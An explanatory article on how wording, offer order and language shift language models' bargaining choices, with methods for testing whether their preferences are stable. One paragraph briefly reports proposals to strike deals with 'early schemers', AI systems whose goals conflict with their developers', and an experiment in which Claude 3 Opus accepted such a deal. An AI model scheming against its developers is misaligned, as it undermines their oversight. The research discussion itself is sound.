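# How wording, offer order and framing change language models' bargaining, and how to test whether their preferences are stable

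## Bargaining by language models and what a stable preference would be

A language-model bargainer is a language model (a program that produces text, such as Claude or GPT) that makes, accepts or rejects offers. It may act for itself or for a person or organisation, called its principal. Its choices can change when a deal is reworded, even if the terms stay the same.

Suppose a model is buying a used bicycle for someone who will pay at most $60 in total. The seller writes, "$55, delivery included," and the model accepts. In a second run with the same model and buyer, the seller writes, "$45, plus $10 for delivery," and the model declines. Under both offers the buyer would get the bicycle delivered for $55, which is $5 under the limit, so the refusal lost a deal the buyer wanted. The wording may not have caused the refusal, because the model might also have declined the first message on another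 try.

### How a language-model bargainer works

The model receives the whole task as text. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), where models trade cars, this text consists of two prompts. The experimenters set the system prompt once at the start, and it gives the model its role, a general strategy, the negotiable terms and a block of preferences. The software rebuilds the second prompt at every turn with the full dialogue so far, the current offer and instructions for the reply.

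In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had buyer and seller agents haggle over groceries. Each prompt states the agent's role and price limit, the item, a short persona and the rules. The model answers with a message to the other side, an action (offer, accept or reject) and, if it makes an offer, a price. The study tested five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

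At each step of a reply, the model computes a probability for every possible next fragment of text, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely fragments. Miceli-Barone and colleagues set it at 1.0, which leaves the probabilities as the model computed them. The same prompt can therefore lead to acceptance on one run and refusal on the next. It makes more sense to ask for a choice probability, the share of repeated runs in which the model makes a given choice, than to ask what the model "would do".

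Because the goal is also text, a model can misread it. In *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024) told a seller that its object had cost 40 units of play money to produce and asked it to get the highest price it could. In 20% of its buying and selling games, GPT-3.5 took the goal to be selling for exactly 40. GPT-3.5 is an old model and this was a crude mistake, but newer models still receive the goal, the limit and the offer as text whose wording somebody chose.

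### Limits, offers and refusals

A party's reservation price is the worst price at which it still prefers a deal to no deal. For a buyer, this is the most it will pay, and for a seller, the least it will take. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) write *b* for the buyer's reservation price and *s* for the seller's. A deal at price *p* is worth *b* − *p* to the buyer and *p* − *s* to the seller. If *b* is at least as high as *s*, every price from *s* to *b* suits both parties. Negotiators call this range the zone of possible agreement, and its width, *b* − *s*, is the total gain they can share. If *b* is lower than *s*, no price suits both parties and they should part without a deal.

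Miceli-Barone and colleagues give the example of a bag of rice that the buyer could get elsewhere for $2.00 and the seller could sell elsewhere for $1.00. Any price between the two leaves both better off. The Nash bargaining solution, a standard reference point in game theory, is the price *p* that maximizes the product of the two gains, (2 − *p*)(*p* − 1). Here that is $1.50, which splits the gains evenly.

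Frontier models sometimes make basic bargaining errors. Bergemann and colleagues report that the models accept deals that lose money and fail to walk away when no profitable deal exists. Such errors are easy to spot by comparing the price with the limit. Instability is harder to see, since the refusal in the bicycle example would look like ordinary hard bargaining.

Some prompts leave the limit out. The buyer's task prompt in *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026) gives a listing price and a target price, tells the model to get as close to the target as possible, and lets it end the talks without a deal. The target is the price the buyer hopes to get, not the highest price it should accept. A model given only a target has to choose its own limit, which wording can presumably shift more easily than a limit stated in the prompt.

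Much of the research uses two simple games. In the ultimatum game, a proposer divides a fixed sum, say $100, and a responder accepts or rejects the division. If the responder accepts, each player gets the proposed share; otherwise, both get nothing. People reject some low offers, though a responder who cared only about money would accept any positive amount. Güth and Kocher (2013), in *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments*, report that proposers offer around 40 to 50% of the sum on average, that responders almost always accept such offers, and that the acceptance rate falls quickly towards zero for offers below 20%.

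Those refusals cost the responder money, but they can still reflect a stable preference. A model that refused every share below $20, however the proposer phrased the offer, would have a consistent preference about division. Accepting "$15 for you" but refusing the same amount phrased as "15% of the pot" would be inconsistent. A test of stability therefore checks whether a model's choices stay the same when the wording changes, not whether they are selfish or sensible.

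In the other game, the alternating-offers model from Rubinstein's *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (1982), two players take turns proposing a division, and whoever receives a proposal either accepts it or rejects it and continues the bargaining. In one version, each player has a fixed cost per round, and if the player who proposes first has the lower cost, the only perfect equilibrium gives that player everything. A line in a prompt about the cost of delay can therefore decide the whole outcome, so it belongs among the terms of the deal.

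### Acting for a principal and acting on its own account

In December 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, ran a week-long marketplace in which AI agents traded real goods on behalf of 69 of its employees, each with a budget of $100. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes how Claude interviewed each employee about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices and in what negotiating style. The answers shaped the system prompt of that person's agent. The agents then posted listings, haggled on the office's messaging system and closed deals without human approval. In the run whose deals were honored, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met to hand over the goods.

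For these principals, an unstable bargainer is a bad agent. They set the limits, and they bear the loss when the agent refuses a good offer or accepts a poor one because of how it was worded. They may not notice when their agent bargains badly. Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once, and in two of them each participant had an even chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. The same seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. One sale is weak evidence, but across 44 items that Opus sold in one mixed run and Haiku sold in the other, Opus got $3.64 more on average, in a market where the median price was $12. Participants still rated the fairness of the two models' deals almost identically, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale.

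Project Deal varied the model but did not test rewordings, so it gives no estimate of instability. It does give a reason to doubt that principals would notice instability, because its participants missed a price gap even though they could look at the results of all four runs. An ordinary customer sees only one run, so the buyer in the hypothetical bicycle example would not learn that different wording would have secured the bicycle.

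Sellers in the project who had asked for an aggressive style got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. Once Anthropic adjusted for asking prices, the style had no statistically significant effect. This evidence is weaker than a randomised comparison because the participants chose their own styles. The result also concerns the instructions an agent receives from its principal, and does not show how the agent reacts to the wording of an offer.

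Developers can also make offers to a model itself. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposes that developers offer compensation to AI systems whose goals conflict with theirs, in return for evidence of the conflict or help with safety work. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes an experiment in which Claude 3 Opus took such a deal more than 75% of the time, though offering money changed its behaviour no more than simply letting it raise its objections with a member of Anthropic's staff. If rewording the offer would have made the model refuse, it is hard to say what it consented to.

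### What a stable preference requires

"Preference" here means a pattern in choices and implies nothing about whether a model has experiences. Researchers who study deals with AIs also define such terms by behaviour. Transformer defines what an AI "wants" as whatever would meaningfully change its behaviour if the AI acquired it. Miceli-Barone and colleagues likewise note that they use words such as "lying" and "believing" as metaphors when writing about models.

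In decision theory, such a pattern should satisfy invariance, which requires that two descriptions lead to the same choice if the decision maker would, on reflection, recognise them as the same problem. In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986), the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman ranked the assumptions behind the theory of rational choice by how hard they are to give up, and put invariance at the top. Theorists had already built models without some of the others, including transitivity, which requires that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

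Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, splits the principle into two requirements, and the evidence on language models bears on both:

- **Description invariance:** a choice should not depend on how someone describes the options. The bicycle buyer's agent breaks this requirement if splitting the price into two parts makes it refuse.
- **Procedure invariance:** a choice should not depend on the method used to elicit it. An agent that names $50 as the lowest price it will take for a bicycle should say yes when someone offers $52. People often favour one option when they choose and the other when they name prices, which psychologists call preference reversal.

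Many people violate the first requirement. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people and to choose between two programmes to fight it. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the first programme. Another group read the same programmes described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die, while under the second there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that 600 would. In that group, 78% chose the second programme.

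Support for the sure option fell from 72% to 22%. Each student saw only one version, so the experiment could not show which students would have answered differently under the other wording, but if the two groups were alike, at least half would have. Language models allow a more direct test, because an experimenter can give the same model both versions hundreds of times, in separate conversations so that it has no memory of earlier answers.

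Tversky and Kahneman also describe a way to satisfy invariance, which is to translate every description into one standard form before evaluating it. For the bicycle, that means adding up the charges and subtracting the total from $60. Both messages then become "a gain of $5", so the difference in wording can no longer affect the choice. They found that people do not make such translations spontaneously.

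A model may not have a settled preference to find. Slovic argues that people often construct their preferences while answering, instead of reporting a value they already hold. If models do the same, then when a model gives two conflicting answers, neither has to be its true preference. This is a bigger problem for a model bargaining on its own behalf than for one bargaining for a principal. The principal's reservation price exists outside the model, so anyone who knows it can check the model's choices against it. Without such a price, an observer can do little more than check whether the model's choices are consistent with each other.

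### Why an answer changes

A model may answer two prompts differently by chance, which is called sampling noise. Suppose the model accepts "$55, delivery included" in 90% of runs. Two runs of that same prompt will then disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). One acceptance and one refusal therefore can't show whether the delivery charge affected the model's answer. Chance was also why Anthropic ran each version of its market twice.

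A presentation effect changes the probability of a choice, say from 90% to 40%, while the terms stay fixed. To isolate it, researchers use payoff-equivalent presentations, which leave the available actions and everyone's payoffs unchanged. *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (2026) uses 40 alternative versions of each game that change only the story and surface form. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) compares the same games under a business framing and a framing about sharing between friends. Running more trials averages out the noise but not the presentation effect. When an agent bargains only once, both can affect the result its principal gets.

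An agent should sometimes change its answer. If the seller raises the delivery charge from $10 to $20, the total reaches $65 and the agent should decline. New information can also justify a different choice, although models do not always use it to their advantage. Miceli-Barone and colleagues varied which side knew the other's reservation price. Game theory predicts that the better-informed side will take most of the gain. With Claude Opus 4.7 on both sides, a seller who knew both prices got 28% of the gain and the less-informed buyer got 69%. When only the buyer knew both prices, the seller got 64%. The better-informed side also got the smaller share with the other four models.

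A change in wording can also change the information an agent receives. For example, a separate delivery charge may suggest that the buyer could collect the bicycle and save $10. If that option exists, the seller's two messages offer different deals, and an agent that declines the second and asks about collection has interpreted it well. To attribute a difference in behavior to wording alone, an experimenter first has to rule out such interpretations by stating in both prompts which actions are available and the payoff of each.

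## How to test whether a choice survives a change of presentation

To test whether the separate delivery charge changed the bicycle buyer's answer, an experimenter fixes the payoffs, writes the offer in several ways and checks that every version means the same thing. The experimenter then runs each version many times, with the options listed in each order, before comparing choice probabilities, because one reply to each message is not enough.

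### Fix the payoffs

*Same Game, Different Story* gives a formal definition of payoff-equivalent framing for games with two players. Let *u*ᵢ(*a*₁, *a*₂) be the payoff to player *i* when the players choose actions *a*₁ and *a*₂. A story about the game has its own names for the actions and its own payoffs, *v*ᵢ. The story is payoff-equivalent if two one-to-one relabelings, ℓ₁ and ℓ₂, match each player's actions in the game with that player's actions in the story, and if for both players and every pair of actions

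*v*ᵢ(ℓ₁(*a*₁), ℓ₂(*a*₂)) = *u*ᵢ(*a*₁, *a*₂).

The two bicycle messages meet this definition as long as delivery is required. If the buyer may collect the bicycle instead, the buyer has three possible actions in the second message and only two in the first, so no one-to-one relabeling exists.

Haggling over several rounds makes it harder to change the presentation without also changing the expected payoffs. A buyer could reasonably infer that a chatty seller would take less than a curt one asking the same price, which raises the expected payoff of a counteroffer. The cleanest tests therefore use a final offer that the model can only accept or decline.

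### Write the variants and check their meaning

Some rewordings reverse the meaning of "yes". An agent that says yes to "Should I accept?" and no to "Should I decline?" is consistent, so the experimenter has to convert each answer into the action it supports. Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Syntactic Framing Fragility*, did this for 23 models and 14 ethical dilemmas. They phrased each proposal in four ways, including "They should rob the store" and "They should not rob the store", and counted disagreement with the second as support for robbery.

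Because of that conversion, some of the inconsistency that Elkins and Chun measured could be a real difference in meaning. Someone who disagrees that a desperate parent "should not" rob a store may think the robbery excusable without thinking that the parent should do it. Elkins and Chun acknowledge that their phrasings may differ in what they imply.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter check in *When Protection Overrides Consequences*. Their benchmark, ProtectionBench, has 285 prompts in which a model decides whether to deal first with a person or animal at little risk or with an object about to be damaged. In one prompt, rain is falling on a spaniel in a waterproof coat and on an unframed watercolor. To test whether their results depended on the wording, they had one model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, rewrite every prompt once. It had to keep the facts, the numbers and both actions in their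 original order, and it could not add hazards, moral rules or further options.

Two other models, GPT-5.6 Terra and GLM 5.3 Flash, then compared each rewrite with its original, without seeing each other's verdicts. Each judge answered four questions:

- Does the rewrite mean the same?
- Does it keep the constraints of the task?
- Is it natural English?
- Does it change the wording substantially?

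If either judge answered "no" to any question, the researchers discarded the rewrite rather than repairing it. This left 262 prompts. The researchers read 50 of the rewrites themselves and found no change of meaning.

The last question matters because a model could easily pass a test whose rewrites changed only a comma. The judges are the weak point because they are language models, which may misread the same things as the models under test. One judge, GLM 5.3 Flash, was also among the four models that Li and colleagues tested on the rewrites. The human check helps, but if the 50 were a random sample, finding no errors is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 6%.

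The size of an edit also affects how often answers change. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, reworded medical cases to different degrees and asked Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, whether the patient could manage at home. As the share of altered text rose from 5% to 60%, the share of changed answers rose from 6% to 14%. An experimenter who compares a light edit with a heavy one may therefore attribute to a particular phrase an effect that comes from the amount of editing.

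### Cross wording with order

Models can favour an option because of its letter or its place in a list. Experimenters deal with this by counterbalancing, which means running every comparison in each order. For the bicycle, half the prompts would list "accept" before "decline" and half would list it after. Two wordings and two orders make four cells. Here are some invented acceptance rates:

| Offer | "Accept" comes first | "Accept" comes second | Average |
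|---|---|---|---|
| "$55, delivery included" | 95% | 85% | 90% |
| "$45, plus $10 for delivery" | 90% | 30% | 60% |

On average, acceptance falls from 90% to 60%, but most of the fall comes from one combination of wording and order. If a firm always put "accept" first, acceptance would fall by only 5 points. An experimenter who reported only the averages, or tested wording and order separately, would miss this.

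Averages can also hide that a model is choosing by letter rather than by content. Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, gave nine models 18 dilemmas with two answers, A and B. They collected 40 replies to each dilemma from each model, half of them with the answers swapped. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 replied "B" all 40 times. Each answer was labelled B in half the prompts, so each got 50%, as it would from a model with no preference between them. Claude Fable 5 changed its letter when the answers were swapped and chose the same answer in 93% of its replies.

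Won and colleagues count a model as locked on a dilemma when the same letter wins a majority in both orders. Opus was locked on 11 of the 18 dilemmas and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on all 18. Some locking can happen by chance. Over 20 replies, a model that picks letters at random will give "A" a majority 41.2% of the time and "B" a majority equally often, with ties the rest of the time. The same letter then wins in both orders on about 34% of dilemmas (2 × 0.412²). Claude Sonnet 5 was locked on 9 of 18, which is not clearly above that rate.

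The lock also depended on how the researchers accessed the model. For Opus, it affected 61% of dilemmas through Anthropic's subscription command-line program, 39% through the plain API and 22% with reasoning turned on. A firm should therefore test its bargaining model in the configuration it will use.

A position bias can also cancel out across questions. In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), a decision model called Jev compared pairs of items in both orders. In one of two studies, it leaned towards the first item on some questions and the second on others, so its average lean towards either position was only 0.003 on the probability scale. Yet swapping the order changed the winner in 8.5% of pairs. Repeating an identical request changed the winner in 1.4% of 493 cases, so chance probably explains little of the 8.5%.

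Five competing offers can be listed in 120 orders, usually too many to run. *BayesBench* (2026) uses rotation instead. Each new prompt moves every option along one place and sends the last to the front, so five prompts put each option in each place once. Averaging each option's probability over the five prompts removes the position bias if each place adds a fixed amount, positive or negative, to the probability of whichever option is there. These amounts cancel because the probabilities in any prompt sum to 1, so the amounts must sum to zero. Under the same assumption, the amount that the first place adds is the average probability of choosing the option there, minus one fifth.

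Rotation mostly keeps the same offers next to each other. An offer that comes right after an expensive one will do so in four of the five prompts, so if the contrast makes it look cheap, rotation does not cancel the effect.

### Repeat each version

Each run should be a new conversation. If a model accepts with probability *p* under one wording and *q* under another, and the experimenter runs each wording *n* times, the standard error of the difference between the two observed rates is

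√( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *q*(1 − *q*)/*n* ).

With 30 runs of each wording and both probabilities near 50%, the standard error of the difference is about 13 percentage points. An observed difference has to exceed 1.96 standard errors, or about 25 points, to be significant at the usual 5% level. For the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference, the true difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors, or 36 points.

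A drop from 90% to 60% is somewhat easier to detect than a drop of the same size around 50%, because rates near 0 or 100% vary less. With 30 runs of each wording, the standard error of the difference is 10.5 points, and the test would detect the drop about four times in five. Detecting a 10-point drop around 50% equally often would take about 390 runs of each wording.

Elkins and Chun ran each phrasing 30 times and report that this is enough to detect effects of 0.30. The unit is Cohen's *w*, a standardised effect size for chi-square tests, not percentage points. They measure fragility as the gap between the highest and lowest rates of support for an action across the four phrasings, and chance inflates this gap. A model that supported an action half the time under all four phrasings would still show an average gap of about 0.19 with 30 runs each. They call models with a gap below 0.2 robust,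 so a model with no sensitivity to phrasing could easily miss that threshold. The average gap they found, 0.52, is much too large for chance to explain.

Setting the temperature to zero removes random variation in the model's answers, but it can make a near-tie look like a firm preference. The software then uses what *The Token Not Taken* (2026) calls greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next fragment of text. If the model answers in one word and gives "accept" a probability of 51%, it accepts every time, just as it would at 99%.

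The model's choice is still sensitive to wording under greedy decoding. If a rewording lowers the probability of acceptance from 51% to 49%, the model switches from accepting on every run to refusing on every run, but a drop from 95% to 55% leaves the observed choice unchanged. If the model reasons before answering, greedy decoding also follows only one line of reasoning, which may not lead to the choice the model makes most often when sampled.

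Elkins and Chun found an average fragility of 0.67 at a temperature of 0.7 and 0.80 at zero. They conclude that randomness partly masks fragility, but the difference was far from significant (*p* = 0.875). The result gives no sign that setting the temperature to zero makes a model more consistent across wordings, so we can rule that out as a remedy.

Identical prompts can get different replies at temperature zero. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) traces this to rounding. Servers process requests in batches, and the shape of a batch affects the order in which the hardware adds up numbers. Because computers round as they add, a different order can change the last digit and reverse the ranking of two nearly equal scores. An experimenter therefore needs to repeat prompts even at temperature zero.

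With some models, the experimenter can read the probability of each possible next token, which gives the probability of each one-word answer without sampling. Yang and colleagues did this with open Llama models. They note that Claude's token probabilities are not available, so its choice probabilities can only be estimated from repeated runs.

### Compare the choice probabilities

With two actions and two wordings, the simplest measure is the difference between the acceptance rates. *Same Game, Different Story* needs a measure that also works with more actions and more wordings, and it uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Let *p* and *q* be the probabilities of each action under two wordings, and let *m* be their average, (*p* + *q*)/2. The divergence is

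JS(*p*, *q*) = ½ KL(*p* ‖ *m*) + ½ KL(*q* ‖ *m*),

where KL(*p* ‖ *m*), the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the sum over all actions *a* of *p*(*a*) log[*p*(*a*)/*m*(*a*)]. In words, suppose someone tosses a coin to decide which wording the model gets and shows you only its choice. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is the average amount of information that the choice gives you about the wording. It is zero if the model behaves identically under both. Because *m*(*a*) is always at least half of *p*(*a*), the ratio inside the logarithm never exceeds 2, so the divergence never exceeds log 2. It reaches log 2 when the two wordings never lead to the same choice.

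The paper's robustness score takes the largest divergence between any two framings of a game:

*R* = 1 − (largest JS) / log 2.

The score is 1 if the framing makes no difference at all and 0 if at least two framings lead to entirely different choices.

Take a model that accepts 90% of the time under one wording and 60% under another. The average distribution is 75% accept and 25% decline. With natural logarithms,

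- KL(*p* ‖ *m*) = 0.9 log(0.9/0.75) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.25) ≈ 0.0725
- KL(*q* ‖ *m*) = 0.6 log(0.6/0.75) + 0.4 log(0.4/0.25) ≈ 0.0541

The divergence is the average of the two, 0.0633. Dividing by log 2, which is 0.693, gives 0.091, so the score is about 0.91.

Although that score seems close to perfect, a model handling 100 good offers would turn down 10 under the first wording and 40 under the second. The score also depends on where the shift happens. A drop in the acceptance rate from 65% to 35% scores 0.93, and one from 100% to 70% scores 0.83, though the principal loses 30 deals per 100 good offers in each case. The score is useful for ranking models, but anyone deciding whether to deploy one needs the acceptance rates.

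### Measure flips against a baseline

Many studies instead report a flip rate, the share of paired trials in which the choice changes when only the presentation changes. This rate is easy to misread because it also counts changes caused by random variation between runs. If a model accepts 80% of the time under both wordings, the wording has no effect. Yet one run of each wording will produce different choices 32% of the time, because the model can accept the first and decline the second (0.8 × 0.2) or the reverse (0.2 × 0.8). Two runs of the same prompt would disagree just as often, so the experimenter needs to measure that baseline before interpreting a flip rate.

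The baseline should average the same-prompt flip rates for both wordings. If the wordings have acceptance rates of *p* and *q*, the flip rate between them is *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*), and the same-prompt rates are 2*p*(1 − *p*) and 2*q*(1 − *q*). Subtracting the average of the same-prompt rates from the flip rate leaves (*p* − *q*)². For the model that accepts 90% and 60% of the time, the flip rate is 42%, the baseline is 33%, and the excess is 9 points, or 0.3². A 10-point shift in acceptance raises the flip rate only 1 point above the baseline, so flip rates are poor at detecting moderate effects. In simulations by Yang and colleagues, comparing the probabilities for each prompt detected effects that flip rates missed.

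Researchers also define the flip rate in different ways. *PSF-Med* (2026), a test of medical models that answer questions about images, counts a question as flipped if any of its paraphrases changes the answer, so adding paraphrases raises the flip rate. For a model that says yes 90% of the time regardless of wording, the chance of a flip rises from 18% with one paraphrase to 47% with five. When *PSF-Med* counted disagreements over all pairs of paraphrases, the models ranked in the same order. Rankings may therefore hold across definitions, but percentages from studies with different definitions are not comparable.

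The baseline for a test can be a paraphrase of the prompt as well as repeated runs of the same prompt. When Yang and colleagues switched the patient's gender in medical exam questions, DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of cases. When they only paraphrased one sentence, it changed its answer in 14.1% of cases. The two rates were statistically indistinguishable, so the 14.9% rate alone does not show gender bias. In a second set of medical cases, they compared four kinds of edit with both baselines. Of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 produced more change than repeating the same prompt, but 12 of those 14 produced no more than a paraphrase of similar size.

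The right baseline depends on the question. A researcher who wants to know whether describing a price as a loss has a special effect should compare it with ordinary paraphrases. *Framing Matters* (2026) uses this baseline and finds that value-laden narration flips choices 21 percentage points more often than paraphrase, while vivid narration has no added effect. A principal who wants to know whether an agent is stable should use the same-prompt baseline, because an agent is unstable if any paraphrase can make it refuse a good offer, even if the seller's phrase was no worse than others.

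### Allow for many tests, and for finding nothing

An experimenter who tests 20 rewordings at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95²⁰), even if rewording has no effect on the model. The Bonferroni correction reduces this risk by dividing the threshold by the number of tests. Yang and colleagues grouped their tests in sets of 12, so they required a *p*-value below about 0.004. Only 5 of their 120 comparisons with paraphrase met that threshold, all of them for expressive language, such as exclamations and "really", on the smaller of two Llama models.

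The Bonferroni correction makes even one false alarm unlikely, but it can miss real effects. Elkins and Chun used the less strict Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the results that pass. It sorts the *p*-values from smallest to largest, compares each with 0.05 times its rank divided by the number of tests, and accepts every result up to the last one that falls below its threshold. After this correction, phrasing had a significant effect in 61.9% of their combinations of model and dilemma.

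Repeating the same deals more times does not make up for testing too few of them. A thousand runs of the bicycle offer would measure precisely how the model responds to that offer, but would not show how it responds to offers for a car. Many of the 285 prompts in ProtectionBench differ only in details such as the breed of dog, so Li and colleagues calculated their margins of error as if they had 34 independent scenes.

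A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that wording has no effect. In the paraphrase check on ProtectionBench, the 95% intervals for all four models included zero. But the interval for the change in how often Jev put the person or animal first ran from a fall of 22 points to a rise of 10, so a large effect is still possible.

To support a claim of no effect, the experimenter has to set the largest difference that would count as negligible, then show that the whole interval around the measured difference lies within that limit in either direction. Chun and Elkins (2026) set the limit at ±3 percentage points in *The Paradox of Robustness*. Eight models applied fixed rules to cases such as loan applications and grade appeals, with either an emotional story or a neutral passage of similar length in the prompt. The emotional story changed the approval rate by −0.1 points, with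 an interval from −1.7 to +1.4.

That interval describes an average over all the models and cases, based on 14,618 replies. Chun and Elkins calculate that with 20 runs per version, a single comparison could reliably detect only differences of 44 points or more, so the story could still have a large effect in one case and go undetected. Measuring the difference between two wordings of a single bicycle offer to within ±3 points would take about 2,100 runs of each wording if the model accepts about half the time.

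### Change the terms as well

A good bargainer's choices must not change with the presentation, but a model can also meet this standard by ignoring the offer. A model that accepts every offer has a robustness score of 1. So does a model that accepts at random half the time, whatever the offer, because its acceptance rate is 50% under every wording.

Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, found a milder case in Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Its choices between earlier and later payments stayed stable when they swapped the order of the options. They then gave it a deadline of one to five years and offered it $20,000 in six months or a larger sum in ten years. Only the $20,000 could arrive in time, but the model now chose by position and took the ten-year payment 47% to 53% of the time. Raising that payment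 from $100,000 to $500,000 made almost no difference. Several larger models, including Claude models and GPT-5.4, chose the payment that could arrive in time 95% to 100% of the time.

An invariance test needs a control in which the terms change and the choice should change with them. In one of Chun and Elkins's cases, a mortgage applicant has a credit score of 672 and the rules require 680. A story about hardship should not affect the refusal, but raising the score to 700 should turn it into an approval. Across such controls, the models gave the right answer 82.2% of the time, with rates of 97% to 100% in four financial and medical cases but only 44% and 55% in two of the grade appeals. In those two appeals, the finding that emotional stories had no effect is weak evidence of good judgement, because the models often missed a change that should have mattered.

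Li and colleagues used two controls. In one scene, a cat jumps towards a thick carpet while a porcelain cup slips towards a tiled floor. The first control replaces the cat with a rubber ball. In the second, the cat falls from a high balcony and the cup falls into a padded box. Jev dealt with the safer side first in 79% of its answers to the main prompts, but never in either control. Every other model chose the side in greater danger in at least 85% of its answers to the controls. The models could evidently compare the dangers, so their choices in the main prompts need another explanation.

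For the bicycle, the $20 delivery charge can serve as the control because it takes the total over the $60 limit under either wording. Totals of $59 and $61 would make a harder test, because a difference of only $2 changes the correct choice. If the agent accepts 90% of the time at $55 and 88% of the time at $65, its matching answers to the two wordings are not evidence of a stable preference about price.

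## Rewording the deal and changing the language

Translating an offer changes its wording but not its terms. In *The Language of Bargaining*, Sinha, Kumar and colleagues (2026) used translation to test whether language affects how models bargain. They ran 4,320 games in English, Hindi, Punjabi and Gujarati, with the same rules and payoffs in every language.

### Bargaining in four languages

GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Haiku played three games designed by Bianchi and colleagues, always with two different models against each other. The first was the ultimatum game over $100. In the second, a buyer and a seller with price limits haggled over an object. In the third, two players with different stocks of two goods could trade them. The models played 360 games for each combination of game and language.

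In the ultimatum game, responders accepted 93.1% of the time in English, 86.7% in Punjabi and 84.4% in Gujarati. Punjabi is 2.9 standard errors below English and Gujarati is 3.7 below, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain either gap. The order of the Indian languages is less certain. Another version of the paper, with fewer games and a fourth Indian language, Marwadi, reports acceptance rates of 98.2% in English, 96.0% in Punjabi, 94.7% in Marwadi, 92.4% in Gujarati and 87.6% in Hindi. English is highest in both versions, but its lead over Punjabi is 6.4 percentage points in one and 2.2 in the other.

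Sinha and colleagues also reworded the prompt twice, and in a third variant they wrote it in the language of the game. These are the acceptance rates:

| Prompt | English | Gujarati | Punjabi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 84.4% | 86.7% |
| First rewording | 93.3% | 78.3% | 70.0% |
| Second rewording | 93.3% | 73.3% | 75.8% |
| Written in the language of the game | 91.9% | 75.3% | 68.9% |

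In Punjabi, the first rewording lowered acceptance by almost 17 points, more than twice the original gap between Punjabi and English. Someone who looked only at the English column would miss this and conclude that language matters but wording does not. The rates in both reworded rows are whole multiples of 1/120, which suggests 120 games each. If so, the Punjabi drop is 3.7 standard errors.

The English column may not test rewording. In the Indian languages, the prompt included a line stating that each agent speaks and bargains only in that language, and ended with "Negotiate accordingly." The English prompt had no such line. If the rewordings changed only that line, all four English figures come from the same prompt, and the 1.4-point difference among them is noise.

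Under the first rewording, switching from English to Punjabi changed how the players divided the money more than it changed the total. The responder averaged $34.83 in English and $21.96 in Punjabi, while the two players' average payoffs totaled $98.33 in English and $96.67 in Punjabi. Responders accepted less often in Punjabi, 70% of the time, so the total there could have been at most $70 if every refusal had left both players with nothing. The effect of the language also depended on how the rest of the prompt was worded. Under the second rewording, the responder averaged $36.38 in English and $29.67 in Punjabi, a smaller gap that was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests (*p* = 0.085).

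The other two games fit this pattern. In the version with Marwadi, the buyer and the seller had a total gain of 20 to split. They agreed in 97% to 100% of games in every language, but the seller's average share was 6.9 in English, 7.5 in Hindi, 8.4 in Gujarati, 11.1 in Punjabi and 12.3 in Marwadi. In the trading game, the players exchanged 17 units on average in English and 18 to 20 in the Indian languages, but the first player's average payoff stayed between 29.0 and 29.8 out of 60.

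### Language or identity

The instruction about language may also change how the model bargains. "You speak and bargain only in Punjabi" describes a person, and "negotiate accordingly" could lead the model to imitate how such a person is expected to act. The Marwadi result makes this more plausible, because Marwadi is close to Hindi, yet sellers gained 12.3 in Marwadi and 7.5 in Hindi. Sinha and colleagues attribute the difference to a stereotype of Marwadis as shrewd traders, which the models could have learned from their training text.

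Alternatively, the models may know Marwadi less well than Hindi and bargain differently when they struggle with a language. An experimenter could separate these explanations by telling one agent it is a Marwadi speaker but having it bargain in English, and having another bargain in Marwadi without being told who it is. If the stereotype is responsible, only the first agent should sell at higher prices.

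The paper's claim that language can matter more than the choice of model does not fit the results of its own sale game. In English, GPT-4o gained between 19.3 and 20.5 as a seller, depending on its opponent, while GPT-3.5 lost between 7.5 and 12.1. That difference of about 30 is much larger than the 5.4 between English and Marwadi. Because the difference is so large, GPT-3.5, a weak model that sold below its own limit, had a large influence on the averages. All four models are at least two years old, so the sizes of these effects are a poor guide to what a current model would do.

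### One sentence after a suggested number

Newer models can react strongly to much smaller changes. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings* (Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.4, on a form with an answer already filled in. In one of its two games, four players each take between 0 and 30 tokens from a shared pool, and each token is worth less the more the group takes. The group does best if everyone takes 11 or 12. A player who cares only about its own payoff, and expects the others to do the same, takes about 18.

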